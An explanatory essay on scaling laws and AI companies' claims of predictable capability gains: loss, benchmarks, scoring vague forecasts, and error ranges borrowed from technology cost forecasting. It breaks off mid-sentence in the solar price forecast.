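# How reliable are AI companies' claims that capability gains are predictable?

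## Training loss, scaling laws and capabilities

A scaling law is a fitted formula that estimates an AI model's error or test score from its size, its training data or the amount of computing used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI companies often say that spending more on training brings predictable gains in what their models can do, and much of the support for that claim comes from scaling laws. But these laws usually predict how well a model guesses the next word of a text, and many other conditions must hold for better guesses to lead to a useful ability.

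In a November 2024 article on doubts about scaling, TIME traced the idea to researchers at the Chinese technology firm Baidu, who showed in 2017 that more data and computing power brought mathematically predictable improvements in systems for images, speech and language. OpenAI coined the term "scaling laws" in 2020, and AI firms then bet hundreds of millions of dollars on larger computing clusters. When press reports in late 2024 suggested diminishing returns, a spokesperson for Anthropic, which develops Claude, replied, "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws." That may well have been accurate, but the reports were about disappointing new models, and a model can disappoint its users even when its prediction error follows the scaling laws.

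### Pretraining and its loss

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. As Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model estimates the probability of each token in a sequence from the tokens before it. The training program then computes how badly the model predicted the real sequence and adjusts the weights to make that sequence more likely. After weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developer has a base model.

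The measure of how badly the model predicted is its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Once the model has read the first three words, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the figure that counts is the one for "chocolate". Collect the same figure for each of the other tokens, take the negative natural logarithm of every one, and average them. With invented probabilities for two models, and each word counted as one token, the sum goes like this:

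| Next word | Weaker model: probability | Negative log | Stronger model: probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.53 | | 1.84 |

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The average is called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, about 12.6 for the weaker model and 6.3 for the stronger. It can be thought of as the number of equally likely words the model is effectively choosing among. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits and measures how far the model could compress the text. This is why Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

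The training loss that matters for forecasting is this average after pretraining, measured on held-out text or code, which the developer kept out of the training data. A lower loss is better. OpenAI publishes it as log-perplexity.

Losses from different companies are hard to compare because companies may split text into tokens differently and test on different text. Suppose a second company's software splits "chocolate" into two tokens, and its model gives the whole word the same probability of 0.02. The weaker model's total of 7.60 is then divided by four tokens instead of three, so the loss drops from 2.53 to 1.90 even though the predictions are no better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) lists both differences among the obvious problems with using loss as a common measure, but still favours publishing it.

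### Post-training and tests of ability

A base model continues text. Post-training, which covers all the training after pretraining, turns it into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as mathematics or code. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Training loss reflects only pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

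Researchers test the finished model on downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions or writing working code. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for overall ability. Scores on all of these can rise without any change in the base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Earlier improvements came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

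### The power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Within a family of models that share a basic design, final loss follows a predictable power law in compute, data and model size, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it. For compute, the general form is

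L(C) = E + aC^(-b)

where L(C) is the loss after training with C operations. E is a floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The constant a sets how far above the floor the curve lies. The exponent b sets how fast the gap closes as compute grows.

The floor exists because language is not fully predictable. After "I really like", one writer continues with "chocolate" and another with "swimming", and no model can predict with certainty which it will be. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits the loss into the entropy of the language, which no model can get below, and an excess that better models can remove. OpenAI's researchers had already named these parts irreducible and reducible loss in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). The power law applies to the reducible part. Even *Scaling Laws for Neural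 Language Models* (2020), which reported straight trends with no sign of bending, added that they "must eventually level off" because of the entropy of language.

Take an invented case with E = 1.60, a = 7.92 and b = 0.05, and raise compute tenfold at each step:

| Training compute (operations) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Base-10 log of loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.500 | 2.100 | -0.301 |
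| 10^25 | 0.446 | 2.046 | -0.351 |
| 10^26 | 0.397 | 1.997 | -0.401 |
| 10^27 | 0.354 | 1.954 | -0.451 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, which removes about 11% of what remains. Each step therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before (0.054, then 0.049, then 0.043). Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times more compute.

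The last column falls by exactly 0.05 every time. Subtracting E from both sides of the formula and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log a − b log C, which is a straight line with slope −b. This is why scaling-law charts use logarithmic axes. A plot of the total loss, without E subtracted, is a curve that gradually flattens.

E is also the hardest part to know. A model's loss on a given word doesn't show how much of it was unavoidable, so researchers have to estimate E along with a and b, and a wrong estimate may go unnoticed at first. Suppose the true floor is 1.60, but a forecaster assumes 1.70 and fits the curve through the first two rows of the table. At 10^26 operations the forecast misses by 0.0015, which would be easy to overlook. At 10^30 it misses by 0.016, about half the reduction in loss that the last tenfold increase in compute would have brought. *From Approximation to Emergence*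 (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the law as a local empirical model. It describes the range over which it was fitted, and the forecast horizon (how far past the last data point the forecast reaches) matters a great deal.

### Curves against compute and trends over time

People call two different things predictable. One is how loss changes with training compute, as in the curve above, which lets a developer estimate about what the loss will be if it trains the same kind of model with ten times the compute. The other is how loss or some other score changes over calendar time, where people expect the past yearly rate of improvement to continue. The two trends can look identical on a chart, but the second also depends on how fast companies raise their spending and on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that reach the same result with less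 training compute.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls over time, or by how much the capability achieved with a fixed amount of compute rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes both measures. GPT-5 is a likely example of such progress because it outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks and OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

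*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) multiplies training compute by an algorithmic multiplier to get "effective compute". For the largest models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. With a middling value of three for efficiency, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the reducible loss on the invented curve falls by about 13% a year. If the company stops increasing its training compute while its methods improve as before, effective compute grows only threefold a year, and the reducible loss falls by about 5% a year. The trend over time then loses more than half its slope, even though the scaling law still holds perfectly.

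Even that probably overstates how reliable the trend is, because progress in methods depends partly on spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated efficiency gains at about 2.1-fold a year, below an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold, and attributed 88% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on scale. Such changes do little for small models but a lot for large ones. If compute stopped growing, much of the apparently steady improvement in methods might stop too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, the assumption that researchers need compute for experiments to find better methods at all.

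Trends over time can also speed up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's published loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka wished for the same plot against training compute. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the acceleration came from adding compute faster and how much from reaching a lower loss with the same compute.

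### Three links from spending to useful abilities

Forecasting what AI will be able to do requires three predictions: loss from money and methods, task scores from loss, and useful abilities from task scores. Uncertainty accumulates with each step, so a forecaster who is 80% confident in each prediction, assuming the earlier ones are right, should be only about 50% confident that all three are right.

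Scaling laws cover only part of the first link. They take the amount of compute as given, so forecasters must separately predict whether the company will buy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, with the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion, and warned that companies may cut back sharply if revenue does not follow.

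For the second link, loss is a useful but incomplete guide. Kaplan writes that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss is an average over every token in the test text, while a task may depend on very few of them. A model could go from failing at adding large numbers to doing it reliably with little change in its average loss, because sums are rare in ordinary text. Addition is one of the standard examples of a sudden gain. Models improved sharply at it once people prompted them to work step by step, whereas one might have expected gradual improvement with size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's loss chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

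The relation between loss and scores also shifts over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index even when base-model perplexity stayed the same. Their scores rose 52% as fast as the trend for the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. There is similar evidence from OpenAI, whose chart thezvi reads as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years in which post-training supplied nearly all the progress. On that reading, knowing the loss in advance would not have been enough to predict most of the gains.

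The third link has the least mathematics behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do better on pre-release tests than in practical use. One cause is contamination, where test questions are in the training data and a model can score well by memorising the answers. Another is that tests leave out much of what real work involves. In one study the report cites, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with it.

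## Working out what a company has claimed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 essay "Three Observations" that people can apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money on AI and get "continuous and predictable gains". He meant gains in intelligence, which he said roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run a model. His evidence was the scaling laws, most of which describe loss. The statement could be true of loss but false of intelligence, so anyone checking it must first decide which of the two to test.

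### Four kinds of claim

Most statements about predictable progress belong to one of four kinds. The examples here are invented, and each is specific enough to score:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss at a given compute | With 10^27 operations, our next base model will reach a loss between 1.95 and 1.96 on this held-out text. |
| A named benchmark at a given compute | With 10^27 operations, our next model will answer 70% to 80% of the questions on this exam. |
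| Overall capability by a date | By the end of 2027, our best model will score at least 10 points above today's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index. |
| A particular ability or effect on the world by a date | By the end of 2027, the maintainers of these 50 software projects will accept at least half of our model's bug fixes unchanged. |

The first two hold compute fixed. The last two also depend on spending and progress in methods, and are usually the ones investors and governments care about.

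Success with one kind of claim is weak evidence for another. Kaplan's December 2026 post gives examples, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports in Japanese. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, the capability index in Anthropic's comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149). Someone who had forecast all these losses perfectly and assumed that a lower loss meant a more capable model would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

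### What the companies have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a claim close to the second kind in the January 2025 essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". Amodei wrote that scaling up training leads to "smoothly better results on a range of cognitive tasks". As an illustration, a model that cost $1 million might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Amodei names no benchmark and measures scale in dollars rather than compute. The pattern also can't continue beyond a $10 billion model, which would already solve every task. In the same essay, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, which is a claim of the third kind.

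Pachocki's November 2026 post ties abilities to loss. According to the excerpts in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics", and "further transformative capabilities" should follow at about 0.68 to 0.7. This is half of a claim of the fourth kind, because it includes an ability but no date. In another excerpt, Pachocki writes that a similar "avalanche" of basic advances in pretraining "could conceivably" arrive as early as 2027. But anything with a 1% chance of happening "could conceivably" happen, so the claim wouldn't be false if 2027 passed without one.

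Kaplan writes more carefully that loss "can be used to forecast the strength of a model after its pretraining". This doesn't cover gains from reinforcement learning, which may account for most of the difference between the three Sonnet models.

The loosest of these statements is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes AI systems as "becoming exponentially more powerful". Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in each period, which has no meaning without a unit. Training compute has a unit, and it has grown exponentially. For capability, the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the index uses item response theory, a method that places models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. The spacing of that scale is partly a matter of convention. If a company's models score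 130, 140 and 150 in successive years, their scores rise by the same amount each year. Converting each score s to 2^(s/10) gives 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768, so the scores now double every year even though the models' test answers are the same.

Companies also admit that they can't foresee what a training run will produce. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Chinese-language account in 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家*, it describes large training runs as experiments whose results often stun the people running them. In the same essay, Pachocki strongly expects the pace of progress to last until recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs at thezvi, summarises the timing as "in a few years" in a reply also titled *An Alien Mind*. A person can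 be confident about the overall pace without knowing which ability will come next, so confidence about the third kind of claim isn't a reason for confidence about the fourth.

### Six questions to ask

A claim is ready to score once six questions have answers: which quantity, as a function of what, over what range, with what error, by when, and who can check. The statements above do poorly:

| Statement | Quantity | As a function of | Range or date | Who can check |
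|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: predictable gains | Intelligence, no unit | Money and other resources | "Arbitrary amounts" | Nobody, without a unit |
| Amodei: smoothly better results | Share of coding tasks, no named test | Training cost | $1 million to $100 million | Anyone, given a test and the costs |
| Pachocki: abilities in the next loss range | "Transformative capabilities" | Loss | 0.68 to 0.7, no date | OpenAI for the loss, the public for the abilities |
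| Kaplan: loss forecasts strength | Strength after pretraining, no unit | Loss | Not given | Mainly Anthropic, which has the base models |
| Anthropic: exponentially more powerful | Power, no unit | Time | Not given | Nobody, without a unit |

None of the five comes with an error range.

The question about range matters most for benchmarks, because a percentage has a ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI gives GPT-3's 2020 score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, as 43.9% and GPT-4's 2023 score as 86.4%, a rise of about 14 points a year. Another year at that rate would have brought the score to just over 100%, but GPT-4o reached only 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't trained on the answers can't score much above 93%, and random guessing scores 25%. Claims about MMLU were informative only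 between those two limits, and companies have now stopped reporting the score.

Error ranges matter when the difference between two scores is small. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. Because these ranges overlap, readers could not tell from the figures whether a company that had promised a two-point lead over its rival had achieved it.

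Claims about loss are the hardest to check. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measured its models on held-out data from its own codebase, which outsiders don't have. OpenAI concedes that this data is limited. Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it. Anthropic also used its own code, so according to Kaplan only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Oaoage reports that Kaplan also warns that a company can change its loss figure by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. A company making a claim about loss should therefore fix the test text and format in advance, and ideally an outsider should hold the text.

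### Rewriting a vague statement

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" and called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. As it stands, the forecast can't fail. Nobody knows when the medium term ends, and any improvement is extremely significant to someone. The remark about slowness helps, though. If the recent pace was disappointing, the coming improvements must at least be faster. A scoreable version might read:

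> In the two years after GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise at least 1.5 times as fast as in the two years before it (80% probability).

The quantity is the best index score among OpenAI's released models as a function of time, so extra spending counts in the company's favour. Epoch AI can calculate this from published scores. It should use one version of the index for all four years, or a change in the index might be mistaken for a change in the models. A few dozen similar forecasts from the same company could show whether 80% was the right probability, which a single outcome can't do.

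The forecaster chose the 1.5 and the two years, and Pachocki might reject both. The best remedy is to ask the company to agree to the wording. Failing that, a forecaster can write a lenient version (any speed-up at all, within three years) and a strict one (double the pace, within one year) and score both. If both come true or both fail, the vagueness didn't affect the result. If only one comes true, the original statement was too vague to count for or against the company.

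### Whether the claims could be proved wrong

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one, and they think the strong one can't be tested. The weak hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law in compute. They consider it falsifiable, since a curve that went flat would refute it, but uninteresting on its own, because people care about loss only for its supposed connection with ability.

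The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Its supporters argue that a model can predict unfamiliar text well only by compressing it, and can compress it well only by modelling the world that produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take "emerge" to mean that an ability appears sharply and at a point nobody could easily have predicted. Because the hypothesis includes this unpredictability, it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. If the next model has no new ability, supporters can always say that a later one will.

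The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. They write the power law without a floor, and a flat curve would refute that version. If the law has a floor E, as in L(C) = E + aC^(-b), the curve should flatten anyway, and a disappointing result may only change the estimate of E. The invented curve from the previous section had losses of 2.100 at 10^24 operations and 2.046 at 10^25, and a forecast of 1.997 at 10^26. Suppose the real model's loss at 10^26 is 2.010. That is a bad miss, because the loss fell about a quarter less than expected. But a power law with a floor of 1.94 and an exponent of 0.18 fits all three points, and that exponent is within the range of 0.07 to 0.35 that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote from early work on scaling. The company could correctly announce that its loss still follows a power law, although the improvement available from more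 compute has shrunk from about 0.40 to 0.07. The claim is falsifiable in practice only if the company publishes values for E, a and b before the run, with an error range around the forecast.

Their argument works against the version of the strong hypothesis they describe, and they limit it to the hypothesis "in its current guise". But a forecast can be testable without naming the abilities. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year but can still forecast how many will. Similarly, an outside group could list 40 tasks on which today's models score below 10%, and the company could predict that ten times the compute will bring at least eight of them above 50%. That prediction could easily turn out false. The outside group has to draw up the list, since a company could fill its own with tasks that its unreleased model already does. Individual abilities may sometimes be predictable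 too. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included a forecast, based on smaller models, of GPT-4's performance on part of a coding test. AI Snake Oil, a newsletter sceptical of AI hype, acknowledged in 2024 that emergent abilities become predictable if someone finds a measure that changes smoothly, but said such measures were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

A second objection is that it is unclear whether intelligence tests measure a common ability in machines. In humans, scores on different tests correlate, which is a reason to think the tests do measure one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, who raise this objection, dismiss reported IQ scores of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3 as "effectively meaningless". This is a problem for claims of the third kind, since a single score for overall ability makes sense only if the tests behind it measure something in common. It matters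 much less for claims of the fourth kind, because software maintainers, for example, can accept or reject a model's bug fix without a theory of machine intelligence.

### What "scaling has broken down" could mean

Sceptics' claims need the same treatment. Someone who announces that scaling has broken down might mean that a new model's loss came in above the fitted curve, that the loss is on the curve but the next step costs too much, or that a new product disappointed its users. At the end of 2025, for example, someone could reasonably say both that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI and that AI progress was speeding up. On thezvi's reading, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI found that overall AI capability improved faster in the later part of that period, starting roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning.

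Neither of them is about the scaling law. If OpenAI used about the same compute and methods for several base models in a row, the law predicts about the same loss for each, so a flat line over time would match its prediction. GPT-4.5's extra scale worked if judged by loss, but a reasoning model with a worse loss easily beat its index score. Raschka, who is discussing pretraining, reasonably reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that there is no plateau, but that wouldn't address the complaint of a customer who had found GPT-4.5 disappointing.

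AI Snake Oil was right in 2024 that scaling laws describe perplexity and not useful abilities. But its own forecast could hardly be scored, because it said that scaling might continue for "a couple of orders of magnitude" or might already be over. It also gave "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, a term it said had never been clearly defined. The word "alone" makes that forecast even harder to test, since every leading model now gets a great deal of post-training. A sceptic who wanted to be held to account could predict that the next base model's loss will be above the top of the company's published range.

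### Decisions that rest on predictability

Investors in AI need every link from spending to useful abilities to hold, and they need customers to pay for the result. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), an August 2026 post on OpenAI's computing strategy, describes a cycle in which "better economics fund the next wave of progress". The post gives figures for the present, such as a model that used 54% fewer output tokens than a leading rival on a coding index. It doesn't give the size of the next gain, its date or an error range, so an investor who treated the cycle as a forecast would have to estimate all three.

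Safety testing relies on predictability in a less obvious way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company safety frameworks that set out how and when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks also name in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training build biological or chemical weapons. These if-then commitments need accurate tests. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, points out that they suit people with very different views of AI progress, because they require no action until a model crosses a threshold.

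That is true on the day of a test, but between tests the company relies on a forecast. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, aimed for assessments after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures show the reasoning but may not match today's rules. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the middle estimate from the previous section, a fourfold increase takes about six months and a sixfold increase about eight.

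Such a rule is safe only if no dangerous ability can go from absent to serious within one interval. That is a claim of the fourth kind, and smooth loss curves are weak evidence for it. On the invented curve, four times the compute lowers the loss at 10^26 operations by less than 0.03, and nobody can tell from that figure whether a model has learned to help with a weapon. Adding separate clocks for post-training was sensible, because the three Sonnet models gained ten index points between them at almost constant loss. Anthropic later added a capability index to its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under the policy, to track progress over time.

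The limits Pachocki proposes would rely even more on loss. Each company would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If abilities depended on loss alone, this would stop them from improving. Kaplan objects that companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov estimates from the open-weight models that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming the result also holds for the leading companies.

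## Error ranges from forecasts of other technologies

None of the company statements in the previous section included an error range. A forecaster can estimate one from the errors of similar past forecasts. AI's record is short, but cost data for transistors, solar panels, plastics and other products go back decades, and many of those costs fell fairly steadily.

Researchers test such trends with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data available at a past date and then compared with what happened. For solar panels, a researcher might fit a trend to prices up to 1990, extend it to 1991, 1995 and 2000, and compare each forecast with the real price, then repeat this from 1991, 1992 and so on. This is a harder test than fitting a line to the whole series, because a line can fit past prices closely and still predict the next year's price badly.

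### Costs against time and costs against production

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas for unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product. It uses hindcasts on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data.

| Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore's law, generalised | Time |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production (everything made so far) |
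| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard's law | This year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative production and this year's production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. In the generalised version, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aeroplanes, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

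Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, and the Sinclair formula did worse over long ones. The Nordhaus formula, which uses both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but made such large and inconsistent errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Because time and cumulative production usually rise together, their effects on cost can't be separated in the data, and the extra term mostly fits noise. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

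The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why Wright's law and Moore's law should nearly tie. Suppose cost changes exponentially at a rate μ (negative if cost is falling) and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r:

cost = p₀e^(μt) and cumulative production = x₀e^(rt)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first gives

cost = p₀ × (cumulative production / x₀)^(μ/r)

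which is Wright's law with an exponent of μ/r. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give figures that let a reader check this for solar panels. The log of cost changed by −0.121 a year and the log of cumulative production by 0.318. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.38, and their direct estimate of the exponent is also −0.38. In other words, each doubling of production cut the cost by 23%, production doubled every 2.2 years, and so the cost fell about 11% a year.

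Cumulative production also grows very smoothly, since one bad year hardly changes the running total. Wright's law could show a clear advantage only where production grew erratically, which was rare in these data.

The same ambiguity affects AI, where a scaling law resembles Wright's law and a trend in scores over time resembles Moore's law. As long as compute grows at a steady exponential rate, forecasters can't tell from past data which of the two would still hold if that rate changed.

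Solar power is going through such a change now. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives total installed capacity as 2,393 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including about 511 added that year. That is growth of about 27%, compared with 37% a year in the data of Lafond and colleagues. If Wright's law holds, the cost of panels should now fall by about 9% a year instead of 11%, whereas under Moore's law the slowdown should not affect the rate.

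Lafond and colleagues also ran their own hindcasts of Wright's law on 51 technologies. They used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess, and Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

### A random walk with drift

The most useful error range comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, which left 53. They then treated each cost as a random walk with drift:

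yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in yₜ, so a drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The noise nₜ is the difference between the change in year t and the drift, and its standard deviation is K.

A random walk and a trend line lead to different forecasts after a surprise. Suppose a shortage leaves the price of a product 20% above its trend. Someone using the trend line would expect the price to drop back to it the next year, while someone using the random walk would expect the usual percentage fall from the new, higher price. In a random walk, shocks are permanent and accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

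For each forecast, they averaged the latest m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extended that drift from the latest cost. The average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because everything between them cancels out. In the main test m was 5, so each forecast used six years of data. They made every forecast the data allowed from 1 to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in total.

The 6,391 forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they overlap heavily and long series supply far more of them than short ones. By a count from the published series lengths, 1,270 are about American milk, and only nine technologies have long enough records for a 20-year forecast. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets with the same structure and compared the real errors with the simulated ones. The pattern stayed much the same when they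 gave each technology equal weight or removed half of the technologies at random.

### What a short history costs

If the random walk is right and each year's noise is independent, the average squared error is

E[(ℰ/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecast error ℰ is the log of the actual cost minus the log of the forecast cost. K̂ is the forecaster's estimate of the yearly noise K, calculated from the same m yearly changes used to estimate the drift. Dividing ℰ by K̂ makes errors comparable between stable and volatile technologies. The horizon τ is the number of years ahead, and E[ ] is the average over many forecasts.

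On the right-hand side, the τ term is there because every year ahead adds a new shock. The τ²/m term comes from misestimating the drift, which produces a forecast error proportional to the horizon and so a squared error proportional to τ². The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for errors in K̂, since a few calm years can make a technology look much steadier than it is.

With five yearly changes and a horizon of five years, the formula gives 4/2 × (5 + 25/5) = 20. The square root is about 4.5, so the typical error is 4.5 times the yearly noise. With 16 yearly changes it is about 2.8 times. The table shows other cases:

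| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes | Drift and noise known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

For a technology with yearly noise of 0.15, a five-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 2.0 when it is based on five past changes, and 1.5 when it is based on 16. A 95% range is wider, extending 8.8 times K̂ on either side of the forecast with five past changes and 5.5 times K̂ with 16.

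The formula doesn't work when m is 3 or less, because the average squared error is then infinite. An AI trend that began with reasoning models in late 2024 has only about two yearly changes so far, too few for the formula.

More frequent measurements help only somewhat. If a forecaster has 60 monthly changes instead of five yearly ones, and each month's noise is independent, the typical five-year error falls from 4.5 to 3.2 times the yearly noise, because 60 changes give a much better estimate of the noise. But the estimate of the drift is no better, since it still depends on the first and last points of the same five years.

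Farmer and Lafond found that real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, which makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large. They attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that one year's noise resembles the last year's. They write the noise as vₜ + θvₜ₋₁, where vₜ is the new shock in year t and θ is the share of the previous shock that carries over. With θ = 0.63, a shock that lowers the log of cost by 0.10 this year lowers it by another 0.063 next year. Good years therefore come in runs and take longer to cancel out against bad ones. A run of good years also makes the estimated drift too steep. For a five-year forecast from 16 past changes, autocorrelation raises the typical error from 2.8 to 3.6 times the yearly noise.

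Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the real ones. Their estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, which gave predicted errors that were too small. The higher value probably also covers things the model leaves out, such as trend breaks (lasting changes in a trend's slope or level). This makes it a doubtful description of how shocks work, but forecasters mainly need error estimates of the right size.

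### The solar forecast and what happened

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the 33 yearly changes in their data, the log of the price had a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15. The central forecast for the 17 years to 2030 is therefore a change of 17 × −0.10 = −1.7 in the log, which brings the price to about $0.15 in 2013 dollars.

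With autocorrelation, the variance of the forecast is

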